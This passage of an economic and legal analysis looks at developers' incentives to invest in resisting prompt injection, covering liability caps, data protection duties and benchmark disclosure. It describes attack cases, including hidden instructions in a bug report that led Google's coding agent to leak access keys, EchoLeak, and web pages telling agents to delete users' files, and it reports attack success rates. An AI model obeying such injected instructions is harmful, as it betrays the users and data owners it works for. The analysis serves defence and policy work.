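The deployers would cover that $100,000 if they could act together, because they would share the other $900,000. But each one's share would be only $90,000, so none would cover the shortfall alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and finds that separate bargaining over fees doesn't solve it. Competition makes the problem harder to solve, because a safer model for everyone gives no deployer an advantage over its rivals.

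The shortfall can be large. In Tsoy's model, the developer's general training carries over imperfectly to each deployer's particular tasks. A parameter *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well it carries over. If the developer charges by subscription, has bargaining power *φ*, and sells to deployers that also do some training of their own, its training is

*φ*^(1/(1 − *ρ*))

times the amount that would maximise the industry's profit. With both parameters at one half, it does a quarter of that amount. The deployers make up the difference with their own training, so the final products are no less safe, but the industry pays more than it needed to.

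Deployers have fewer ways to compensate when a developer underinvests in fixing prompt injection, because only the developer can train a closed model. They can add classifiers or restrict the agent, but these are imperfect substitutes. If deployers can do nothing themselves, the developer's underinvestment does leave the products less safe. In that case, Tsoy's formulas imply that a developer charging per token always does less training than would maximize the sum of profits and consumers' gains from trade. A developer charging by subscription can do more training than that if deployers compete fiercely.

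Competition between developers may not close the gap. In an informal extension of the model, Tsoy finds that competition lowers fees without changing how much developers invest in safety. A rival's offer lets the deployer demand a lower price, but each improvement in safety still adds the same amount to the fee. The extension assumes that switching developers is costly and that deployers can't choose a developer for its safety. If deployers could compare models and switch easily, competition might do more to close the gap.

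Tsoy also considers transferring part of the deployers' existing losses to the developer. Investment stays the same, because the developer raises its fees to cover the new cost. The one-developer model, where a larger share of losses always means more spending, gives a different result because it counts different losses. The deployer's expected losses already influence the fee, so they affect the developer before any transfer. Losses to people who take no part in the bargaining do not affect the developer this way.

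### Data owners and attackers

Many data owners are in that position. A client whose records sit in a deployer's files doesn't bargain over the price of the model, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. An appendix adds this harm, and counting it can lower the best level of safety training. More training reduces the harm from each use, but it also makes the model cheaper to run a business on, so deployers use it more. If much of the harm would remain however well the developer trained the model, the extra use can add more harm than the extra training prevents.

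That possibility matters for prompt injection if some of the weakness is permanent. A company might respond to a more resistant model by connecting an agent to files it would previously have kept separate. The company might then face fewer successful attacks but lose more in each one.

The models also leave out how attackers respond. Gordon and Loeb hold the chance of an attack fixed, and Tsoy assumes that accidents increase in proportion to use, but real attackers choose their targets. If one developer makes its model harder to attack, some criminals will move to a weaker model, so the developer will gain more than society does and could spend too much. Other criminals may give up because the crime is no longer profitable, which helps everybody, including people using rival models.

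Attackers also learn, so a defence can lose value after deployment. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve injection once and move on. Spending in the one-developer model should therefore be an annual cost. If a developer cut it after one good year, its old training might be less useful against new attacks.

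Both models also assume that buyers understand the risk. If deployers can't tell a resistant model from a weak one, they won't pay more for the resistant one, and the developer's share shrinks further. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful. But if that training makes an agent refuse legitimate instructions, the developer may lose customers, which gives it a reason to stop training earlier.

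### Release dates, autonomy and copying

A developer may also release a model before finishing work on its defences. Suppose two more weeks of training would move $40 million of sales to a rival. The developer would lose the profit on those sales, but society would lose much less, because the customers would still get a model, even if they liked it less. This gives the developer a reason to release earlier than society would want, unless the rival's model is so much easier to attack that the delay would do more harm than good.

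In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the cost of automating work to fall quickly while the cost of checking it stays tied to human time. Companies would then have a private reason to deploy agents that nobody has properly checked, since they keep the gains and others bear part of the risk. This theoretical argument explains why a race to release models could reduce spending on defences, but it doesn't show that a particular developer released a model early and left it easier to hijack.

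Limits on what an agent may do can also reduce a developer's sales, even when they prevent losses. Customers will pay more for an agent that finishes a long job alone than for one that keeps asking permission, and a developer that charges per token earns more when agents work for longer. But the defense CaMeL nearly triples the number of tokens an agent uses, so a developer could earn more from customers who adopted it, as long as the higher bill didn't drive them away.

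Rivals can copy some defences. CaMeL's design is public, so a competitor can build its own version without paying for the original research. Copying spreads protection cheaply, which is good for society, but it reduces the reward for inventing the next defence. Training a model to resist attacks is harder to copy if the developer keeps its attack examples private. Secrecy gives the developer more reason to invest, but other companies, whose models are often vulnerable to the same attacks, then have to find those attacks themselves.

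### Developers that run their own agents

A developer that runs its own agent deals directly with the customers an attack harms. It has to investigate the incident, repair the product and win back trust, and it can lose all the product's revenue as well as the model fee. In the one-developer model, running its own agent could raise the developer's share from 4% to 25% and quadruple its spending.

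A company selling agents built on someone else's model is in a different position if its customers remain accountable when the agents fail. A bank's losses would then affect the vendor only through what the bank is willing to pay and whether it stays a customer. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, Constantin (2026) reports that Mick McNeil, who runs the agent company Deliverance AI, thinks no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection. McNeil's company benefits when banks remain accountable, but Tsoy assumes the same arrangement.

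SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes how a researcher at Aikido Security attacked the code repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. He submitted a bug report with hidden instructions, and the agent handling it leaked Google's own access keys for Gemini, GitHub and Google Cloud. Google patched the flaw within four days. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, which exposed its customers' data. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and EchoLeak was probably harder to fix, but the difference is consistent with developers fixing flaws faster when they bear the harm themselves.

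Test results fit the theory less well. Google runs Gemini inside its own email and office products, so it should have a strong reason to make the model resistant to prompt injection. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in the Gray Swan competition. Gemini 3 Pro did much better in the rerun of old attacks, so the incentive may have taken time to work. Differences in technical skill or priorities could also matter more than who bears the loss.

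A developer that runs its own agent may spend heavily on defences around that agent, such as classifiers, approval rules and blocked links, because they protect the agent's customers soonest. The developer's other customers share in any improvement to the model itself, but they don't automatically get these defences.

### What is known about real losses

The best evidence on injections outside the laboratory is a count of attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most came from a small number of templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

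Many such instructions have aims other than theft. Google searched a public archive of web pages for known injection patterns and got an overwhelming number of false positives, many of them in articles about prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, the genuine injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine tricks, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. A few pages tried to make an agent delete all the files on its user's machine, but Google thought this simple attack was unlikely to work.

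Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would roughly triple in a year. SmarterArticles reports that detections of indirect injection by the security company Check Point rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Google looked at public pages and Check Point at prompts, so their figures cover different things. A detection also doesn't mean that the attack worked.

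Researchers keep showing that serious attacks are possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. These demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not how often criminals do it or how much they steal. The Hacker News reports that Alibaba Cloud's prompts to agents also asked for operating instructions, but there is no loss figure for those prompts either.

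Estimating losses from attempts requires several more numbers, and small changes in them can greatly affect the result. Suppose agents perform one billion web tasks a year and read 50 pages on each. If one page in 100,000 contains an injection, agents will encounter one in about every 2,000 tasks. Suppose also that 5% of the injections are malicious, that 10% of those would work on a model without special training, and that each successful attack costs $10,000. The yearly loss would be $25 million.

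All of those assumptions except the frequency of injections are invented, and even that could be far off, because agents don't visit pages at random. The calculation also leaves out email, where an attacker can choose the victim. If the average theft cost $1 million, the yearly loss would be $2.5 billion.

### Could modest spending be enough?

On the original curve, a $25 million loss would justify spending only $4 million a year across the whole industry, and a $2.5 billion loss would justify $49 million. A hundredfold increase in the loss therefore raises the best level of spending only about twelvefold. Even a large underestimate of losses has a limited effect on that level, which makes the case for modest spending stronger than it first appears.

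Evidence on what developers spend is indirect. OpenAI's GPT-Red and Google DeepMind's continuous testing of Gemini both need researchers and a lot of computing. A team of ten people costing $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year before any computing, which is more than the $4 million that the low estimate of losses would justify for everyone. Even a company might find it hard to calculate its own total, because training that helps a model resist injected text can also make it better at following its rules in other situations.

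A developer might also reasonably put off some of the work if few criminals are attacking today and agents have limited access. Each new generation of models has been easier to train to resist prompt injection, or developers have become better at training them, so a dollar spent next year may achieve more than a dollar spent now.

This argument's weak point is that known losses differ from *L*, the loss that would occur without any spending. If *L* is $100 million and developers spend the ideal $9 million, the remaining loss is $10 million. Someone who mistook that $10 million for *L* would recommend spending only $2.2 million. Losses may be low today because developers, deployers and users are spending money and effort to prevent them. Some deployers also avoid risk by not giving agents access to valuable data. This loses the value of the work those agents could have done, which doesn't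 appear in a list of thefts.

Known losses probably also exclude some successful attacks. A company that finds its stolen data online may never trace the theft to an email its agent read months earlier, and companies that do may prefer not to tell anyone.

Rare disasters are even less likely to show up in past losses. Suppose a flaw in a popular agent has a 1% chance each year of leading to $5 billion of theft. The expected loss is $50 million a year, but there is a 95% chance that five years will pass without an incident. The models also work poorly for losses this large. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, and Tsoy assumes that the penalty for skipping extra safety training is small.

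The stronger evidence of underinvestment comes from comparing developers. Dziemian and colleagues found large differences in models' resistance to prompt injection, and general capability explained little of them. A developer whose model is much less resistant than its rivals' could probably improve it a lot by using methods that already work elsewhere, and those early improvements are the most likely to be worth their cost. This reasoning doesn't apply to the developer with the most resistant model. Its next improvement may be expensive, and outsiders can't tell whether the developer should spend more without knowing what that improvement would cost and what losses it would prevent.

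## How contracts and data protection law pass the loss down

How much a developer spends on resisting prompt injection depends partly on how much of the resulting loss it bears. Deployers could recover some of their losses by making claims against the developer, but the developer writes the contracts that limit those claims. Under standard contracts, a deployer that suffers a large loss can usually recover a few percent of it at most. Data protection law also gives the deployer most of the duties towards the people whose data leaked.

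### What the standard contracts provide

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one contract for businesses and another for individuals. The table compares OpenAI's business agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). The dates of the business contracts come from *OpenAI Business Terms* and *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, records kept by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Both business contracts were still in force in those versions in October 2026.

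| Contract | Version | Warranty | Cap on the developer's liability | Who answers for an agent's actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, business | 1 January 2026 | Service matches its documentation; otherwise "as is" | Payments in the past 12 months | Customer |
| Anthropic, business | 17 June 2025 | None on the service; "as is" | Fees in the past 12 months | Customer, for all activity under its account |
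| OpenAI, consumer | 1 January 2026 | None, including that content will be secure | Payments in the past 12 months or $100, whichever is greater | User |
| Anthropic, consumer | 8 October 2025 | None, including for security | Payments in the past six months or $100, whichever is greater | User |

A buyer who takes a service "as is" accepts its faults. OpenAI gave businesses some protection in its May 2025 agreement by promising that the service would match its documentation, and it included the same promise in an April 2026 version for US government buyers. After a prompt injection, the promise would help a buyer only if the documentation had overstated the model's resistance.

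Both business contracts also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. Anthropic's exclusion explicitly covers lost data and goodwill, and its limits apply even when Anthropic has been negligent. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows claims for indirect losses if OpenAI breaches its own security measures or its duty of confidentiality, but the cap still applies. An ordinary injection probably wouldn't count as such a breach, because the model can follow an attacker's instructions while every server and access control works as designed.

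OpenAI's liability cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, according to the current terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026). ConductAtlas counts clauses of this general type at 281 of the 343 companies it tracks. AI developers appear to have adopted the software industry's usual terms rather than written special ones to avoid paying for prompt injections.

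OpenAI has a more specific rule for agents. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that customers who use its personal agents, called "dots", or similar features are "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Customers must also set appropriate limits and review what the agent does and sends, and they connect outside apps at their own risk. Anthropic's business contract has no separate clause on agents, but it leaves the customer to decide where a person should review the model's output.

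New agent features often launch as previews, as OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome did, and customers have even less protection during the preview. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement excludes all liability for beta services.

Google's and Microsoft's terms similarly limit the companies' liability. ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud caps its liability at twelve months' fees. The consumer cap it quotes for Google is $200 or twelve months' fees, whichever is greater, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Microsoft's consumer terms that took effect on 24 October 2025 added rules for Copilot Actions, which let the assistant carry out tasks (Microsoft, 2025). Office Watch reports that Microsoft gives individual users no warranty for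 Copilot and holds them responsible for any actions it takes. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service* (2026) mentions a liability cap of $10.

These consumer caps are far smaller than the losses an agent could cause. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, even if an injected instruction made the agent empty their bank account. Consumer law in some places overrides such limits, and all of these developers' terms allow for that.

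### Copyright claims and security failures

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's legal costs and damages when an outsider sues them. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend business customers against claims that their services or outputs infringe intellectual property, and neither applies its liability cap to that promise. Neither makes such a promise for lawsuits over data that an agent leaked. Google Cloud's additional indemnity for AI services includes Gemini, but only generally available versions. In 2023, Microsoft made its business customers a similar promise for copyright claims.

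Developers are therefore willing to accept unlimited liability for some harms. Copyright risk is probably easier for them to accept than the risk of a leak, because much of it comes from their own choice of training data and a single court ruling could settle it for every customer. The cost of a leak depends on what each deployer has connected to its agent, which the developer usually doesn't know when it sets its prices.

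Customers also indemnify developers. If a patient sued OpenAI because a clinic's agent leaked her records, OpenAI's May 2025 agreement would require the clinic to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, provided the claim related to the clinic's own application or data. The cap would not limit that payment. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to data they provided, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of contract. This clause is narrower than the description in the security newsletter secureagentics, which says customers cover claims over their use of outputs.

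### A $5 million loss

Suppose a deployer pays a developer $200,000 a year and loses $5 million to a prompt injection. Under a cap of twelve months' fees, the deployer can recover at most $200,000 from the developer, or 4% of the loss. It bears the other $4.8 million unless someone else, such as an insurer, pays part of it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business contracts would apply this cap, and so would Google Cloud's terms, as reported by ConductAtlas.

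The deployer could easily recover less. Suppose it spent $150,000 investigating the leak and the rest of its loss was lost business. If an arbitrator counted only the investigation as a direct loss, the deployer would recover 3% of its total loss. The line between direct and indirect losses is hard to predict. In 2016, a US appeals court ruled on a claim by a marketing company whose email list hackers had taken from its supplier, Silverpop. The court treated the list's lost value as an indirect loss, so the contract barred the claim.

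To recover anything, the deployer has to show that the developer did something wrong. That is difficult when the developer sold the model "as is" and never promised that it would resist injections. If the deployer has a one-in-four chance of winning the full $200,000, its expected recovery is $50,000, or 1% of the loss, before legal fees. For a preview feature, the deployer could recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic and nothing from OpenAI.

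| Situation | Most the deployer recovers | Share of the $5 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct losses reach the cap | $200,000 | 4% |
| Only $150,000 counts as direct loss | $150,000 | 3% |
| Preview feature, Anthropic | $1,000 | 0.02% |
| Preview feature, OpenAI | $0 | 0% |
| No breach of contract, or all losses excluded | $0 | 0% |

A developer could still face a large bill if one flaw affected many customers. With 1,000 deployers in this position, it would owe at most $200 million for $5 billion in losses. But each deployer would probably have to pursue its own claim. Both companies send business disputes to binding arbitration, and Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. Arbitration is usually private, so one deployer's success may not help the next.

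In the one-developer model, a developer that bears 4% of the loss spends $1 million when the ideal is $9 million, and one that bears 1% spends nothing. A real developer's share includes more than contract claims, because it can also lose sales and reputation. Tsoy's result suggests that raising the liability cap might not change much, because the developer would charge higher fees to cover the added liability.

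That result assumes deployers understand the risk they are taking. Secureagentics describes a chief executive who believed the company could hold the model's provider responsible if an agent went wrong. A buyer who believes this won't demand a lower price for a less resistant model. A higher cap could then strengthen the developer's incentive, because the developer would have to pay for losses its customers had overlooked.

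### What large customers can negotiate

Large customers probably get better terms, but there is little public evidence of how much better. For example, the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved a modified version of OpenAI's business agreement on 30 April 2026. OpenAI dropped the customer's duty to indemnify it, replaced arbitration with the government's own dispute procedure, and removed the liability limits for fraud and for injury or death caused by negligence. It kept the twelve-month cap for ordinary claims over leaked data.

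Even these changes are weak evidence of bargaining power. Federal law generally prevents agencies from promising open-ended indemnities, so OpenAI could hardly have sold to them without removing that clause.

A private company can ask for a higher cap in its order form, which takes priority over OpenAI's standard agreement. Buyers of business software often seek a "super-cap", a higher limit that applies only to data breaches. With a super-cap of five times annual fees, the deployer in the example could recover up to $1 million, or 20% of its loss. A small company that signs up online can't negotiate a higher cap. If the largest customers can protect themselves this way, they have less reason to press for better terms for everyone.

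### The deployer's duties to data owners

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has largely kept in its own law, assigns different duties to controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. A company that connects an agent to its customer records is normally the controller. It cannot transfer that role to the developer by contract, because regulators look at who actually makes the decisions about processing.

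The controller must secure the data to a level that suits the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. After a breach, it must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. (In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours.) It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A company that fails in these duties can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

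If an injection makes a support agent email a customer's medical history to a stranger, the deployer has to report it, as secureagentics points out. This gives deployers a reason to restrict their agents, but the reporting deadline only starts to run once somebody notices the leak. The EchoLeak attack concealed its source, so a company might never have learned that it had anything to report.

A successful attack doesn't prove that the deployer broke the law. In a December 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach alone does not show that security was inadequate. But the court required the controller to prove that its security was adequate, so a deployer would have to justify giving its agent access to those records and explain why it thought its safeguards were good enough.

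The developer's own role depends on what it does with the data:

- **Processor.** A developer that runs its model for a business, following the business's instructions, is usually a processor. OpenAI (2025) attaches a data processing addendum to its business agreement for this purpose. The developer then has its own legal duty to keep the data secure, and it must tell the controller promptly about any breach.
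- **Controller.** A developer that uses data for its own purposes is a controller for that use. This applies when OpenAI or Anthropic trains models on consumers' conversations.
- **Neither.** A developer that publishes an open-weight model and never handles the deployer's data has no GDPR duties for that processing.

Anthropic can designate models as "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs it may keep and review for safety even if it had promised a customer not to retain them. Anthropic says it processes this data on the customer's behalf when the customer uses a cloud platform. A regulator might disagree, because Anthropic decides whether and why to review the data.

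The processor's security duty could give developers a reason to improve their models. Since the law refers to the state of the art, a regulator could argue that a developer fell short of that duty if its model followed injected instructions that its rivals' models resisted. The developer could reply that its systems were secure and that the deployer chose what the agent could send, and to whom. That argument is stronger when the deployer, rather than the developer, runs the agent's software.

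When a company buys an agent from a vendor that uses someone else's model, the vendor is usually the processor and the model's developer is a subprocessor. The vendor remains liable to the company if the subprocessor fails to meet its data protection duties. If a subprocessor that Microsoft used for Copilot failed in this way, the customer would seek compensation from Microsoft first, and Microsoft would have to recover the money from the subprocessor.

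The United States has no general federal privacy law, but every state has a breach notification law. These laws generally require the business that owns the data to notify residents, and a business that holds data for another to notify the owner. Since January 2026, California has required notice within 30 days. State laws mostly cover particular kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, medical information and passwords, so a leak of ordinary business emails may require no notice.

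### What a data owner can recover without a contract

Data owners who have no contract with the developer are not bound by its liability caps. In the EU, they can claim compensation from the controller for financial loss and distress. They can also claim from a processor, but only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. If both are responsible, each can be liable for the full amount, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other.

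Compensation per person is usually small. The data owner has to show some harm, although a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough. In a 2024 case over data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that €100 could be appropriate for loss of control over personal data alone. If an injection exposed 10,000 people's records and everyone claimed that amount, the total would be €1 million. Many people would not bother to claim, so the controller would probably pay much less.

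California gives some victims a stronger claim. If a business fails to take reasonable security measures and a thief takes certain unencrypted data, each affected resident can seek between $107 and $799 without proving a financial loss. For 10,000 residents, the total is about $1.1 million to $8 million. The claim is against the business that failed to protect the data, normally the deployer. The deployer in the earlier example could owe about $8 million and recover at most $200,000 from the developer.

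Most other states with general privacy laws leave enforcement to their attorneys general, so victims there would have to bring other claims, such as negligence. Those claims might also make the developer liable, but they face their own obstacles.

A company that owns leaked data has fewer options. The GDPR protects people, so it doesn't entitle a manufacturer to compensation when its designs leak from a supplier's files. The manufacturer would have to rely on a confidentiality agreement with the supplier, if it had one, or pursue the thief.

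### Shared responsibility

Developers often defend this division by comparing it to cloud computing. Under Amazon Web Services' "shared responsibility model", Amazon handles security "of" the cloud by protecting the buildings, hardware and underlying software, while customers handle security "in" the cloud by protecting their accounts and deciding who can open their files.

There is a good case for making deployers pay at least part of the loss. They choose what an agent can read and do, and they know how valuable the data are. A hospital can keep patient records away from an agent that reads strangers' email, whereas the developer may not know the agent has access to those records. If the developer paid for every leak, deployers would have less reason to be careful. The developer would also have to raise its prices, so a company using an agent to sort newsletters might help pay for the risks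 a bank takes.

The objection is that deployers cannot repair a closed model. A cloud customer who accidentally makes a folder public can fix the setting, but a deployer whose model obeys hidden text can only work around the weakness. The cloud comparison therefore implies that the developer should be responsible for that weakness, yet the contracts leave most of its cost with the deployer.

The cloud model divides the work of preventing attacks between provider and customer, but it doesn't make the provider pay in full when its own part fails. Google Cloud applies a twelve-month liability cap too. However, cloud providers have a well-understood job that they can mostly do reliably, which isn't yet true of AI developers defending against prompt injection.

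Asking users to supervise agents also has limits. OpenAI's terms require customers to review an agent's actions and communications, but people use agents largely to avoid doing the work themselves. In an attack like EchoLeak, there is no action for the employee to approve. Secureagentics quotes the UK's data protection regulator, which wrote in January 2026 that making end users responsible for governance "is unlikely to be workable in all cases". The regulator suggested that suppliers might eventually have to build in robust controls before deployment, but it does not yet require this.

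## What buyers can learn about a product's resistance

Standard contracts leave deployers with most of the loss from a prompt injection and guarantee almost nothing about how well the model resists one. A deployer could still protect itself by choosing a more resistant product or refusing to pay full price for a weak one, but it is currently difficult to tell which products are more resistant.

### The market for lemons

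*The Market for "Lemons"* (George Akerlof, 1970) explains what happens when buyers can't judge quality, using the example of used cars. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon (American slang for a bad car) but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners of better cars decide not to sell.

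Suppose a resistant agent costs its developer $85 per user per month to provide and is worth $100 to a deployer. A weak agent costs $50 and is worth only $60, because the deployer expects to lose money to attacks. If half the agents on sale are resistant and deployers can't tell which, they will pay at most $80, the average value. The resistant agent's developer then loses $5 a month on every user, so it can leave the market or stop spending on resistance. Once deployers realise that only weak agents are left, they will pay $60, and developers won't build resistance even though it would add $40 in value for $35 in cost.

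AI developers differ from Akerlof's used-car sellers in two ways. A developer chooses how good its product will be, which makes the problem worse because it can save money on training and still charge the average price. It also knows less about its product than a car seller does, because it knows how the model did against its testers' attacks but not how it will do against the ones criminals invent next year.

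Akerlof listed some ways that markets cope with buyers' uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. AI developers' contracts offer no guarantee against injection. Brand names help a little, but a developer can have an excellent reputation for reasons unrelated to its products' resistance to injection.

Deployers can also run their own tests, which VentureBeat recommends to every buyer because a deployer's prompts, permissions and data differ from those in the developer's test. But a small test can't separate good models from mediocre ones. If each attack succeeds independently, an agent that falls for 0.5% of attacks has a 61% chance of resisting 100 in a row, and an agent that falls for 2% still has a 13% chance. A deployer would need thousands of attacks to compare the two reliably. The attacks would also have to be good, because developers are most likely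 to have trained against the ones that are easiest to find.

### What developers publish

Most buyers therefore depend on what developers publish. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures about prompt injection and found that no two matched. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, with and without safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google said Gemini 3 had become more resistant but gave no attack success rate. Meta had tested the guardrails it offers for its open-weight models, not a model in a product.

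The way a score is presented can also make a large change look small. OpenAI's robustness score, where higher is better, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is one minus the attack success rate, that rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about eighteenfold.

OpenAI has published much more since then. For GPT-6 Astra, it reported Gray Swan's results over repeated attempts and results from its own automated attacker. The table updates VentureBeat's comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic, using Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It also adds Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model in November and described the tests in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Google and Meta rows show what VentureBeat found in spring.

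| Developer and product | Tasks | Attempts | Safeguards | Tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, tool use, computer use, browsing | 1, 10 and 15 on Gray Swan's benchmark | No injection-specific ones on that benchmark | Gray Swan and Anthropic |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's benchmark; GPT-Red's indirect attacks | Up to 15; single attempts | On; not stated | Gray Swan; OpenAI |
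| Google, Gemini 3 | No rate published | None | None | None |
| Meta, guardrails for Llama | AgentDojo's simulated tasks | One score | Off, then on | Meta |
| Reflection AI, Beam | Simulated agent tasks; Gray Swan's automated attacks | One fixed attack; up to 200 | Off, then on; not stated | Reflection AI; Gray Swan |

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's newest card, for those models, again has a section on prompt injection. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on defending Gemini is informative about its methods, but a buyer needs figures for the model now on sale.

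Even the detailed disclosures are easy to misread. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers beat Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, it reported 4.8% for the same model. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had begun testing with some of its general safety classifiers on. A buyer who compared July's figure for Opus 5 with September's figure for a rival would have overestimated Opus 5's resistance relative to the rival's.

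The September results for Fable 5.1 also partly measure an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over the task when one of those classifiers flags a request as possibly dangerous. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs on the benchmark, and in about half of the coding runs. Anthropic found similar attack success rates whichever model answered, so the overall figure is probably still fair.

A buyer also has to check which product a figure describes. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's browser results with safeguards apply to Claude in Chrome and Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer. A company that buys the same model through Anthropic's programming interface doesn't get those safeguards and has to build its own.

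Unlike most of the others, Reflection AI's report shows how a defence affects ordinary work. Its researchers added a short instruction telling the agent to treat fetched text as data. In one of the two tests, this cut the attack success rate from 3.1% to 0.3%, while the share of ordinary tasks that Beam completed fell from 87.6% to 86.6%. They also published results for ten other open-weight models, five of which beat Beam on both tests without the extra instruction on any model.

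However, those tests used a single fixed message as the attack, and Reflection AI warns that the results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. When Gray Swan's automated attacker got up to 200 attempts per scenario, single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. A buyer who saw only the 0.3% figure would think a successful attack was much less likely.

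### How candour can backfire

VentureBeat's comparison opens by reporting that Anthropic had the highest prompt injection figures of the spring, and that attackers had hijacked its model in a browser 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. With safeguards on, the rate was below 1%. The article later argues that the 31.5% figure counts in Anthropic's favour, since the other developers had published nothing comparable. But someone who read only the opening could easily conclude that Anthropic sold the most dangerous browser agent, when the other agents might have done worse on the same test.

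Developers have a reason to publish less about how well their products resist prompt injection. If a developer's browser agent fails against 30% of attacks and a rival's fails against 50%, publishing first will produce a headline about the 30%. The rival can publish nothing and let customers assume its agent is secure.

Letting outsiders attack a model carries a similar penalty. Gray Swan builds its benchmark from attacks that worked in its public competitions. Anthropic explains in its September card that models targeted in those competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because participants tailored many of the attacks to them. A developer that keeps its model out of the competitions can get a better score without having a more resistant model. To correct for this, Anthropic now leaves the targeted models out of its comparison, which is fairer but removes some older models that buyers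 might want to compare.

Economic theory also gives a reason to expect developers to disclose how well their products resist prompt injection. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers with good products can force the others to disclose. If publishing a reliable result costs little, the developer with the best result will publish it. Buyers will then assume the silent developers are worse than average, so the best of those will publish too, and so on until only the worst is silent. The argument requires buyers to notice silence and understand the results. For prompt injection, the first condition may not hold, and the second does not, because a developer can choose a test on which its model looks good.

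Publishing seems to benefit developers when the results are good. Anthropic highlighted resistance to prompt injection as the area of Opus 5's largest agentic safety gains, and favorable press coverage included The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Anthropic had been more cautious about an earlier model, Opus 4.5. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, it advertised that model's gains but admitted that injection was "far from a solved problem".

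Favorable press coverage of low attack success rates rewards resistance, but it doesn't reward a developer for publishing a high rate. A developer that expects praise for a low rate and criticism for a high one will want to choose its tests after seeing the results. Even when a developer has good reasons to change what it reports, the change makes progress harder to follow. Anthropic stopped reporting results for direct prompt injection with Opus 4.6 because, it said, indirect attacks matter more to businesses. VentureBeat agreed with the reasoning but noted that the change made it harder to compare results between years. An earlier Anthropic system card also had a separate section on a live bug bounty, which the September card lacks.

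### What happens to a reported flaw

Buyers can also learn from flaws that outside researchers find. A researcher usually reports a flaw privately to the company, which may pay a reward called a bug bounty. Bounty programmes have rules about what counts as a flaw, and these have often excluded prompt injection.

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, with rewards of up to $20,000, it asked researchers to report problems with the model's behaviour through a separate form because these were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In March 2025, OpenAI raised the top reward for conventional flaws to $100,000. By then it had also given grants to 28 security research projects, in areas that included prompt injection, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in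 bug bounty reward*.

OpenAI later opened a second programme for problems that "fall outside conventional security vulnerabilities", covering agents such as its Atlas browser and Codex. Quinn, a reporter for the technology site Digit, puts the programme's top reward at $7,500, at a time when a conventional flaw could earn $100,000. The gap has probably widened since then. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports a new maximum for exceptional critical findings.

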